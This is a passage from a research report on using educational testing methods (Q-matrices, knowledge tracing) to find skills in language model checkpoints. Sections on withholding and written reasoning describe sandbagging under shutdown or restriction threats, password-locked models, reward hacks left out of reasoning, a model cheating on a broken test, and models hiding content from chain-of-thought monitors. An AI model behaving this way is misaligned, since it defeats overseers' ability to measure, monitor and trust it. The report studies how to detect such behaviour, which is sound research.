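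Liu, Li and colleagues go further and estimate two traits together, ability and the tendency to make an effort. In simulations with 2,000 test-takers and 60 items, their method gave the best ability estimates when the two traits were highly correlated. However, they supplied the true value of F for every answer, so the simulations don't show how well the method works when researchers have to detect low effort themselves. With a language model, that is likely to be the hardest part, and several of the assumptions about students may not hold:

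| Assumption about students | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|
| Effort can change from item to item | Probably, since withholding can depend on an item's topic or apparent purpose |
| Low-effort answers are right as often as chance | Not always, since a model that knows the right answer can avoid it |
| Low-effort answers are quick | Doubtful, since a model can work out the right answer and then give another |
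| More able test-takers make more effort | Perhaps the reverse, since selective withholding takes ability |
| Higher stakes increase effort | Perhaps the reverse, since the stakes may be the reason for withholding |

The third assumption isn't fully safe for students either. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* notes that disengaged answers can also be slow.

Students who "game" a tutor cause the opposite error, because they get right answers without the skill. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker et al., 2004) defines gaming as exploiting regularities in a tutor's feedback and help to get answers and move ahead. How often students gamed the tutor correlated with their final test scores as strongly as their prior knowledge did. Language models can behave similarly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that persistently tried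 to cheat in a cyber security test that a configuration error had made impossible, so a pass could not have been evidence of the intended skill.

Two findings about gaming seem useful for studying withholding. LearnLab's *Baker Choices in LE Space* reports that differences between lessons predict gaming better than differences between students do. By analogy, researchers should look for the situations in which a model withholds before giving each checkpoint a single "honesty" score. LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop* reports that students seem to find new strategies when a tutor is made harder to game, while systems that detect gaming and respond to it have reduced it.

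### Being able to withhold and being disposed to

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that ordinary item response theory suits only capabilities because it assumes that more of a trait always improves performance. A tendency can be too strong or too weak. For example, a model that is too reluctant to answer leaves easy questions blank, and one that is too eager makes up answers to questions beyond its ability.

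There is good evidence that models can underperform when prompted to, but weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that AISI had found models underperforming when prompted but had not yet found them doing so spontaneously. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), however, cites 2024 experiments in which models underperformed spontaneously. Taylor and colleagues describe the scenarios in this kind of work as crafted, so the disagreement may be about how much of the motive a prompt can supply before the behaviour no longer counts as spontaneous.

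*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models underperformed after a prompt led them to expect that high ability would have bad consequences for them, such as shutdown. In its own experiments, models underperformed more when the prompt made them more aware of being tested. On programming tasks, however, the models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform, then produced correct code. The paper suggests that this is because code has to run. Other possible explanations are that the models couldn't write convincingly bad code or that their stated intention had little influence on what they did.

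Test scores can show that a model is able to withhold a skill more easily than they can rule out a disposition to do so. A model that scores lower when told to has this ability. If its score also falls when only the stated consequences change, it is disposed to withhold in that situation. But if its scores stay normal in every situation researchers try, it may still withhold in one they haven't tried. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model that withholds a skill in every situation gets the same scores as one that lacks it.

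### Separating effort from ability

One way to detect withholding is to write items that require the same skill and are equally hard, but give different reasons for asking. Some could be presented with a statement that the answers will help choose a practice exercise, and others with a statement that they will help decide whether to restrict the model. Researchers should assign these statements at random and give a third group of items an irrelevant statement of similar length, because any added text can change the answers.

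A checkpoint can answer both versions without remembering the first, but detecting occasional withholding takes many items. If the model withholds on a tenth of the high-stakes items, its success rate falls only from 90% to 83.5%. Researchers would need about 420 items in each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, assuming independent answers.

Researchers could then add effort to the diagnosis model as a hidden state separate from the skill. If w is the share of items on which a skilled model withholds and r is its success rate on those items, its chance of a right answer is:

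P(correct) = (1 − w)(1 − s) + w × r

A single success rate can't determine both how often a model withholds and how often it is still right when it does. With a slip chance of 0.1, a rate of 57.5% fits a model that withholds on half the items and gets 25% of those right, but it also fits one that withholds on 36% and gets none of those right. The matched items help because the checkpoint has the same skills in both versions. If researchers assume that it tries on the low-stakes items, they can estimate its mastery from those items and the effect of withholding from the gap between the versions.

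The pattern of wrong answers may provide more evidence. Clinicians use multiple-choice tests to catch patients who feign memory problems, because someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 40 four-option items, a guesser would get three or fewer right only about 0.5% of the time. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, given such an instruction, chose option E or F 58% of the time.

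Choosing answers by position is also a weak sign that a model is withholding what it knows, because a model that doesn't know the answer might do the same. Students who guess rapidly seem to choose more by position than by correctness, according to *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*. Researchers would need to compare the model's choices with the ones it makes on items it can't solve.

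Further training on the task provides stronger evidence about ability. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, one team prepared five versions of a Llama model, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team, which had to identify those two, classified only one of the five models correctly without training them and two after training them. But training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every model that had been underperforming. Training on examples from other tasks did not.

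The same training sometimes improved the honest models, which is why it restored ability more reliably than it identified withholding. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that withholds for reasons of its own. With checkpoints, researchers could train copies from before and after a drop in scores. Combined with matched items, the results might look like this:

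| Low-stakes items | High-stakes items | High-stakes items after training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The checkpoint has the skill and shows no sign of withholding |
| 90% | 25% | 90% | It has the skill and withholds when the stakes are high |
| 57.5% | 57.5% | 90% | It had the ability but didn't show it, perhaps because of withholding or the answer format |
| 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | It has partly lost the skill, or the training didn't stop the withholding |

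One example could hardly teach a whole skill, so the third pattern would mean the checkpoint probably hadn't forgotten the skill. The pattern wouldn't show why the checkpoint had done badly.

### Whether written reasoning can show effort

If a model writes in its reasoning that it will answer wrongly, researchers have direct evidence of low effort. They can rely on finding such statements only as long as models don't leave them out, and the findings on whether models can do so have changed during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that reasoning models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking.

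By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, had found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase this control. Both results may be right, because post-training covers many procedures. The researchers also found that models with better pretraining can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but expect models to become harder to monitor in this way.

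AISI came to a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the research, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out its working, including ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The account also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use, so the result shows an ability but not a tendency to use it.

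This control may also be several skills. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between control and how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning varied with the control task and the evaluation. A Q-matrix should therefore have separate columns for different kinds of control until the answers justify merging them. Developers can also miss such a skill because they have no test for it. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

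So far, models seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, bases this judgement on recent incidents that left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in logs. However, that sample would not include incidents that models hid well.

How often a model writes about what it is doing can change between checkpoints, as can how often it mentions a test. Cheng quotes a Google DeepMind experiment on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Early in a small training run, the model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks in its reasoning, and by the end it failed to mention 36.4%. If it had hacked 100 tasks at each point, a count based on its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 64 with no change in behaviour. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible,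 which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Researchers who use written reasoning to estimate F should therefore measure at each checkpoint how often the reasoning reveals withholding. They could tell the model to underperform on some items, count how often its reasoning mentions doing so, and use that rate to correct the other counts. The correction would still be too small if models mention withholding more readily when told to withhold.

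## Testing whether a discovered skill is real

Withholding is only one way in which answers can suggest the wrong list of skills. A search may also pick up noise, item difficulty or a question format and label it a skill. In a Q-matrix, a real skill is something that its items share, that other items lack, and that a model learns and uses as a unit. Seven kinds of test check different parts of this claim. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest:

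| Test | What a pass makes unlikely | How a false skill can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to existing answers | The new skill makes no difference to the fit | A search can find a lucky split among hundreds |
| Prediction of new items | The skill fits only noise in the original answers | The new items share a format or a level of difficulty |
| Repeated training runs | The skill is an accident of one run | Every run learns the same shortcut from the same text |
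| Recovery of planted skills | The method misses skills even when they exist | Planted skills may be easier to find than real ones |
| Agreement with experts | The grouping is arbitrary | People recognise a category that the model doesn't use |
| Traces inside the model | The difference exists only in the scores | The model represents the difference but doesn't use it |
| Training on the skill | The items only happen to improve together | The training teaches an answer format |

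### A small gain in fit and a new prediction

The best-tested example from education is the split of the skill "circle area" into finding the area and finding the radius. A search found this split in the work of 59 students, who got 80% of first attempts right when finding the area and 54% when finding the radius. But only three different problems asked for the radius, so the difference could have arisen because those three problems happened to be hard.

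In *Interpreting Model Discovery and Testing Generalization to a New Dataset*, Liu, Koedinger and McLaughlin (2014) tested the square root explanation on a type of problem that the original data didn't include. If the explanation was right, students should also struggle to find the side of a square from its area.

They checked this on the 82 tenth-graders mentioned at the start of this report, who had worked on 49 different radius problems and 57 different problems about the side of a square. The table shows the share of correct first attempts:

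| Shape | Finding the area | Working back from the area | Needs a square root to work back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 89% | 72% | Yes |
| Square | 86% | 59% | Yes |
| Rectangle | 86% | 77% | No |
| Parallelogram | 85% | 81% | No |
| Trapezoid | 73% | 72% | No |
| Triangle | 73% | 72% | No |

The prediction about squares was right. Rectangles are a partial exception, with a gap of 9 percentage points even though they need no square root.

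The researchers also compared four Q-matrices by how well they predicted held-back answers, where a lower error is better:

| Q-matrix | Skills | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| One area skill for each shape | 56 | 0.28208 |
| Separate skills for working back with circles and with squares | 58 | 0.28087 |
| One shared skill for working back with circles and squares | 57 | 0.28113 |
| Separate skills for working back with every shape | 66 | 0.28104 |

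The best Q-matrix reduced the error by only 0.4%. A useful discovery can produce such a small gain because most of the Q-matrix stays the same, so most predictions hardly change. The size of the gain is therefore a poor guide to whether a skill matters.

Small differences also make it hard to choose between explanations. Splitting every shape gave almost the same error as splitting only circles and squares, and it had a lower AIC. The evidence for splitting circles and squares is much stronger than the evidence for leaving the other shapes unsplit.

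Taking the square root may not be a single skill either. The Q-matrix with two separate skills predicted answers better than the one with a single shared skill. Students' error rate was 22% at the end of their practice with squares but 47% when they started on circles, so practice with squares didn't fully carry over to circles. Every student did the squares first, so the data can't show whether practice with circles would have helped with squares.

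### Whether the skill appears in other training runs

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained five small Pythia models nine more times each, which gave ten runs per model size. The new runs used the same collection of text but different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the text. Average accuracy was similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

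The runs agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two sets of science questions, kappa reached about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two runs would choose the same option 25% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same option on 62.5% of the questions.

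A Q-matrix estimated from one run could therefore fit another run badly, even if both have the same average score. But some of the disagreement between runs probably comes from guesses on items that neither run has learned. Researchers could check whether accuracy on each proposed skill is more consistent across runs than individual answers are. They could also search for skills in five runs of a model and test the resulting Q-matrix on the other five.

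Repeating a run with different seeds can't expose a shortcut that the model learns every time. If the smallest option is usually right in the training text, the model may learn to choose it in every run. Runs on different text are a stronger test. Stable estimates are even weaker evidence when every run starts from the same fixed Q-matrix, as in SkillEval.

### Planted skills and sensible labels

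Researchers can test the search method by planting known skills and checking whether it finds them. *Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) used logic puzzles in which each letter stands for 0 or 1. One clue gives a letter's value, and each of the others sets a letter equal to another letter or to its opposite, forming a chain. The planted skills were working out the first letter in the chain, the second, and so on up to the fifth.

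The researchers trained a small model ten times on different mixtures of these puzzles and recorded its loss on 500 test puzzles at 120 points in each run. When they grouped the puzzles by their loss curves, 61% ended up in the right group. The figure was 38% when they used the trained model's internal activity instead, and about 25%, close to chance, when they used general-purpose text representations.

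This supports looking for skills in how a model improves, not only in how the items are worded. But the method misplaced 39% of the puzzles, even in a simple setting with five known skills. The ten runs also used different mixtures of puzzles, which probably made the skills easier to separate than they would be in one ordinary training run.

A harder test would be to plant a skill in a realistic training run. Researchers could invent a unit of length, add documents explaining it to the training data starting at a chosen step, and mix items about it into a large benchmark. They could also label some items with a meaningless feature. A good method should detect the skill of using the invented unit, date it to after that step, and not report the meaningless feature as a skill.

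Agreement with experts is a different kind of check, because a skill can sound sensible to people and still be wrong for a model. In the logic puzzles, Chen and colleagues found that adding practice with the second letter helped with the fourth, while adding practice with the third made almost no difference. People would expect the third to help, since the fourth depends directly on it. SkillEval's annotators accepted most of its links, but they judged what the items seemed to require, not how models solved them.

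### Why a probe's success doesn't show use

A probe can succeed even if the model lacks the skill. Suppose a probe separates questions that ask for a radius from questions that ask for an area. It may only be detecting the word "radius", which affects the model's internal activity whether or not the model can solve the problem.

A control task can catch some of these false successes. Researchers give each word a random label and train a second probe to predict the labels, which it can do only by memorising words. They then subtract the second probe's score from the original probe's. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used this corrected score to follow 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two Pythia models.

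Even a high corrected score shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. This is one reason the results of a probe for test prompts can conflict with what a model writes about being tested. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change or remove it and see whether the model's answers change.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, compared what can be read from a model with what its predictions depend on. They split the internal activity of seven models into candidate components and looked for small sets that preserved different things:

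| What the set had to preserve | Share of components kept | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The internal activity itself | 73.0% | 0.37 points |
| What a simple readout could extract | 83.4% | 0.47 points |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points |

Much of what a readout can extract therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The exact percentages depend on how strongly the method penalises large sets, and the smallest set also did slightly more damage.

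Probes can also give misleading dates for when a model learns a concept. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly a model's loss depended on the directions in its internal activity that a probe used. This dependence first peaked before the probe's score rose fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in one model and 9 in the other. Using the first of several peaks makes an early date more likely, but the two measures also differed later in training, when the probe's score usually stayed high while the dependence often fell or peaked again. The researchers note that nobody has independently validated the assumption that a probe's score rises as the model learns the concept.

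### Following features through training

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) connected internal changes more directly to behaviour. They used a crosscoder, which breaks a model's activity at many checkpoints into one shared set of features. Each feature responds to a pattern in the text, such as plural nouns, and has a separate strength at each checkpoint, so the researchers could follow it through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models.

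Most features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous word mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features.

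The researchers then tested whether the model used these features. In one task, the model had to choose "are" instead of "is" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted performance on this and two other simple tasks, and keeping only a few dozen restored it.

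A drop in accuracy after removing a skill's features is much better evidence than a probe's score that the model uses the skill, but a false skill could still pass this test. For example, removing features for reading numbers would lower accuracy on radius problems, but also on most other mathematics. Researchers would therefore also need to show that removing the features leaves accuracy largely unchanged on items that don't require the skill.

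The features involved in a task can also change while the skill remains. Ge and colleagues found that three features were each, at different times, the largest contributor to choosing the right verb. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that some features changed from detecting pieces of words to detecting grammatical categories even after accuracy had levelled off. A change in features is therefore not enough to establish when a model learned a new skill.

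Some features may also depend on the method. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites evidence that similar methods find partly different features when researchers rerun them with a different random seed. A feature that supports a proposed skill should reappear in several such runs.

### The classroom trial

Liu and Koedinger tested their discovery by building two versions of a geometry tutor. The control version tracked one area skill for each shape. For circles and squares, the redesigned version tracked finding the area and working back from it as two separate skills. It also emphasized the square root in its hints and on the screen. Both versions stopped giving practice on a skill once knowledge tracing estimated a 95% chance that the student had mastered it.

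They randomly assigned 115 students from six classes at a high school near Pittsburgh. The students took a test with 12 questions, used the tutor for three days, and then took the same test with slightly different numbers. The analysis covered the 91 students who took both tests and used the tutor on at least one day:

| | Control tutor | Redesigned tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned | 57 | 58 |
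| Students analysed | 49 | 42 |
| Average score before | 58% | 64% |
| Average score after | 73% | 85% |
| Circle and square problems that asked for the area | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| Circle and square problems that worked back from the area | 5.75 | 13.4 |
| Average time with the tutor | 105 minutes | 112 minutes |

The final scores differed by 0.47 standard deviations (p = 0.027). After the researchers adjusted for the first test, the redesigned tutor's advantage was about 9 percentage points.

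Part of the redesigned group's advantage could be an artefact if weaker students were more likely to drop out of it. That group lost 28% of its students, while the control group lost 14%. Liu and Koedinger report no sign of a difference in dropout, but they tested only whether the numbers of students who remained, 49 and 42, differed by more than chance would suggest. Comparing the dropout rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.07.

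It's also unclear how specific the benefit was to questions that needed a square root. The redesigned group had an advantage of 13 percentage points on those three questions (p = 0.034) and 6 on the other nine (p = 0.085). Liu and Koedinger conclude that the square root questions drove most of the improvement, but they didn't test whether the two advantages differed. The advantage on the other nine questions also adds up to more right answers per student, about 0.54 compared with 0.39 on the square root questions.

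The redesign combined separate tracking, new hints and more than twice as much practice in working back from an area. A third group given similar hints and extra practice on a different skill, such as finding the height of a triangle, would have shown whether the choice of skill mattered. The trial is good evidence that the discovery led to better teaching, but weaker evidence that the new Q-matrix was exactly right.

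### Training a model on one proposed skill

This kind of experiment is easier with a language model, because researchers can copy a checkpoint and train each copy differently. They should start from a checkpoint that clearly lacks the skill, since otherwise a few examples may bring out an ability the model already has.

Suppose they train one copy to find a circle's radius from its area. What happens to new items of other kinds would help show what the copy has learned:

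| What the training taught | Radius of a circle | Area of a circle | Side of a square from its area | Unrelated problems in the same format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a circle's radius | Improves | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Knowing when to take a square root | Improves | Little change | Improves | Little change |
| Circle area as one skill | Improves | Improves | Little change | Little change |
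| The answer format | Improves | Improves | Improves | Improves |

A control copy should get the same amount of training on other problems in the same format. Suppose accuracy on radius items rises from 40% to 75% in the trained copy and from 40% to 50% in the control copy, while accuracy on unrelated items rises by 8 points in both. The specific gain is then:

(35 − 8) − (10 − 8) = 25 percentage points

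Researchers should also test the model on items that look different from the training examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on narrow sets of bad behaviour. The behaviour carried over well to new subjects within the same kind of task, but much less to other kinds.

### What transfer between skills complicates

Training on one real skill can improve another, so requiring that only the assigned items improve would be too strict. Chen and colleagues trained a model to write questions in Spanish. When three quarters of the training examples came from related tasks, such as writing questions in English and answering questions in Spanish, the model's loss on writing Spanish questions was 4.1% lower than after the same amount of training on that task alone.

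Their own definition of a skill is looser than the one a Q-matrix needs. They count a behaviour as a skill if training on some of its examples improves performance on the rest. Almost any group of similar texts could meet this definition, so they also measured how often training on one group helped with another:

| Data | How the researchers divided it | Share of possible links between groups |
|---|---|---|
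| Alpaca, a set of instructions | By type, such as "list" or "edit" | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | By category of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law, a collection of legal text | By source | 3.9% |

In Alpaca, training on almost any type of instruction helped with almost every other type, as would also happen if the groups were random. The types have sensible names but don't seem to be separate skills. The most convincing evidence for a Q-matrix would be that training on one skill produces a large gain on the items assigned to it, smaller gains on a few related skills that researchers had named in advance, and little change elsewhere.

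Transfer can also come from something other than a skill. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, trained copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on different datasets and tested them on school mathematics problems:

| Training data | Accuracy on the mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| Arithmetic | 13.4% |
| Product reviews labelled by sentiment | 14.6% |
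| Computer code | 19.2% |
| Worked mathematics problems | 45.0% |

Code and product reviews both helped more than arithmetic. Krishna and colleagues suggest that code helped partly because its answers are closer in length to worked solutions than the short answers in the arithmetic data are. They didn't vary length on its own, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

Training on product reviews that were about 20% negative raised accuracy on film reviews from 51% to 77%. When 50% of the product reviews were negative, accuracy reached only 58%. A researcher who saw only the first result might conclude that both datasets require the same skill of judging sentiment, although much of the gain depended on the mix of labels. The control copy should therefore be trained on answers of similar length and, for classification, the same mix of labels.

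Specific gains may be harder to find in larger models. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that helpful transfer between tasks grew with model size in models that handle both images and text. The largest group of tasks that all helped one another had three or four members in the smaller models and nine in a model with 32 billion parameters.

Training can also damage other abilities. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on one task hurt a very different task more when both relied on the same internal components. Keeping those components fixed recovered part of the lost performance. A drop on unrelated items therefore doesn't show that they require the proposed skill, since the training may only have disturbed components that the items and the skill share.

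Some developers choose training data by looking for missing skills. *EvalTree* (2025) reports that a model improved more when new training data targeted its discovered weaknesses than when the data was collected in other ways. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025), He, Panigrahi and colleagues had a stronger model identify the skills missing from a smaller model's wrong answers, then selected training problems that required those skills. As a control, they selected problems worded like those the smaller model had found difficult. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 44.0% to 51.5% with problems selected by skill and to 46.0% with the control. For a Qwen model of about the same size, it rose from 55.8% to 58.4% with problems selected by skill and to 57.5% with the control.

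The control makes it less likely that the gain came only from practice on similar-looking problems. But overall benchmark scores don't show whether the targeted skills improved more than the others. A stricter test would be to train one copy of the model with the real skill labels and another with the same labels shuffled among problems of similar difficulty and length, then compare their gains skill by skill.

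## Where the comparison with human learners breaks down

Training a language model violates most of the assumptions that tutoring methods make about how students learn. Some of the resulting problems have good fixes, but others have only partial ones.

### What counts as practice

A tutor knows which skill each practice problem requires and responds to every attempt a student makes. *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, a Carnegie Mellon University press release about a large study of data from such practice, describes answering questions and getting immediate feedback as favourable conditions for learning.

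A model in pretraining gets immediate feedback too, since every error changes its weights. But the feedback measures how well it predicted the next token, not whether it solved a problem. A web page that works out the radius of a pond gives practice in spelling, grammar and arithmetic as well as square roots, and the training data doesn't separate the practice by skill. Reinforcement learning is closer to tutoring because the model attempts a task and gets a score, so researchers could count the attempts at each kind of task.

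For pretraining, the best substitute is to count relevant documents in published training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and there was evidence that the link was causal. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted documents too, but used a language model to verify the answer in each one. Accuracy was more than twice as high for questions with over 50 verified documents as for those with one to five.

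In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to the checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages. After 400,000 training steps, the logarithm of the document count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled a fact.

Counts were much less useful for predicting individual facts. For each language, the researchers chose the cut-off count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. These cut-offs classified between 60% and 84% of the facts correctly. The English cut-off was right for 82%, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it knew all of them would have been nearly as accurate. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cut-off, largely because it had learned them from English text. A count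 limited to one language can therefore understate how much practice a model has had.

Searching for names also produces errors. A search for "Buffalo" finds both the city and the football team, and misses pages that only say "the team". To avoid this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025, *LMEnt*) labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. They then trained 12 models on the text and recorded which entities came up at each training step. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved for an entity were about it, compared with as few as 27% for one kind of name search.

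Even an exact count would be an imperfect measure of practice because, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out, a model can infer or guess a fact from documents about something else. But counts may still be a better measure than the total number of tokens. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that whether a model had formed a simple internal link between a subject and an answer depended on how often the two had appeared together, regardless of the training step. An OLMo model with 1 billion parameters needed far more joint appearances than one with 7 billion, so the same amount of practice can have different effects in different models.

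Researchers can estimate how often a fact occurs in the training data by searching for the two names it connects, but a skill such as knowing when to take a square root has no names to search for. They could instead ask a language model to label the skills in a random sample of documents from each stretch of training, then use the labels to estimate how often each skill occurs. Some labels would be wrong, but each skill would at least have its own measure of practice.

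### One learner instead of many

Tutoring data cover many students, so researchers can separate a skill's difficulty from one student's quirks. If a model learns to find the radius of a circle late in a single training run, the skill may be hard, or the model may just have been slow to learn it in that run. More checkpoints from the same run don't help, because they all share the same starting weights and the same order of training text. Pooling results from many finished models helps estimate how hard the items are, but it doesn't provide learning curves.

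The best fix is to train more models, preferably on different text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained models on four mixtures of natural and artificial text, with three random seeds for each. One task was to compare people's birth years. When the artificial text mentioned some people far more often than others, the models' answers strongly followed how often people were mentioned until about step 1,000. This early phase was weaker when the artificial text mentioned everyone equally often. Someone who had seen only the models trained on uneven mentions might have mistaken the phase for a normal stage in learning the task.

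Three seeds give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. If acquisition points follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate from three runs. Running many more seeds is practical only with small models, and the results may not carry over to large ones. Researchers should treat each run as one independent learner when they calculate uncertainty, however many checkpoints it has.

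### Skills that a model loses

Standard knowledge tracing assumes that students don't forget, and the Additive Factors Model normally predicts that performance only improves with practice. These assumptions are tolerable for a few days of practice with a tutor, but a language model goes through several stages of training with different goals, and it may lose skills in one stage that it learned in an earlier one.

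In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting item by item. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a training stage on 12 benchmarks. Teaching models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics often improved. A single forgetting rate for all skills could not describe these differences.

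Lucky guesses complicate the count. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option items and guesses the rest, both before and after a training stage. Its accuracy is 70% each time. If it guesses afresh, the share of items that it gets right before and wrong after is:

40% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5%

Harmon and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the share of lucky guesses before the stage by the share of wrong answers after it. The correction here is 10% × 30% = 3%, so 4.5% of the items still look forgotten even though the model has forgotten nothing. Multiplying the shares works only if lucky guesses and later errors are independent, but both happen on the items that the model doesn't know, so the correction is too small. Fewer items would falsely look forgotten if the model tended to repeat its guesses.

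Some of the real losses may not be forgetting either. Harmon and colleagues found that models specialised for programming sometimes answered a simple factual question and then continued with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Researchers should therefore test every checkpoint with such examples before concluding that it has lost a skill.

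Models also forget during pretraining. Gottesman and colleagues tested one of their models every 20,000 steps and found that it both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, perhaps partly because it had learned more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget.

If researchers add a chance of forgetting to knowledge tracing, they should let it differ between skills and between training stages. They could then report the periods when the model had each skill instead of a single acquisition point. For example, the model might have gained a skill between checkpoints 12 and 13 and lost it between 30 and 31.

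### Learning rates depend on how much practice researchers include

In 2023, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues reported in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* that students start with very different knowledge but improve at similar rates. They used 27 datasets with 1.3 million attempts by nearly 7,000 learners. Their model gives each student an individual learning rate. For an item that requires one skill, it is:

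log-odds of success = α + β_k + (γ_k + δ) × t

The new term, δ, is how much faster or slower than average this student learns. The other terms are the same as in the Additive Factors Model.

The researchers found that students at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, while those at the 75th needed about 4. The gap was much smaller for learning rate, with about 8 opportunities at the 25th percentile and about 7 at the 75th.

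*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, 2024) found the same pattern among more than 15,000 students working on six mathematics topics, and *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found it in general chemistry. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, a laboratory study with a different design, also found no stable differences in how fast people learned movement sequences without being taught them.

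However, the estimates from tutoring data depend on how much of each student's practice goes into the model. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted it to 26 of the 27 datasets. In the 20 where the comparison was possible, they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill:

| Estimate | Median change with only the first ten attempts |
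|---|---|
| How much students differ in starting knowledge | −1.5% |
| How much students differ in learning rate | +118% |
| Average learning rate | +18% |

One likely reason is that learning curves level off. A straight line fitted to a student's first ten attempts is steeper than one fitted to 300, so mixing short and long records makes the differences between students harder to detect. The length of a record also depends on the student, since many tutors stop giving practice once a student has mastered a skill. Lee and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, and they don't conclude that students learn at very different rates. The 2024 replication doesn't settle the question either, because it used the same model on the same kind of data.

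With checkpoints, the researchers themselves choose how long the series is. Take two invented training runs that both start at log-odds of −2 (12% accuracy) and approach 2 (88%). Run A covers half of the remaining distance every 10 billion tokens, while run B takes 20 billion, so A learns twice as fast. The table shows the slope of a straight line fitted to the log-odds, with a checkpoint every 10 billion tokens:

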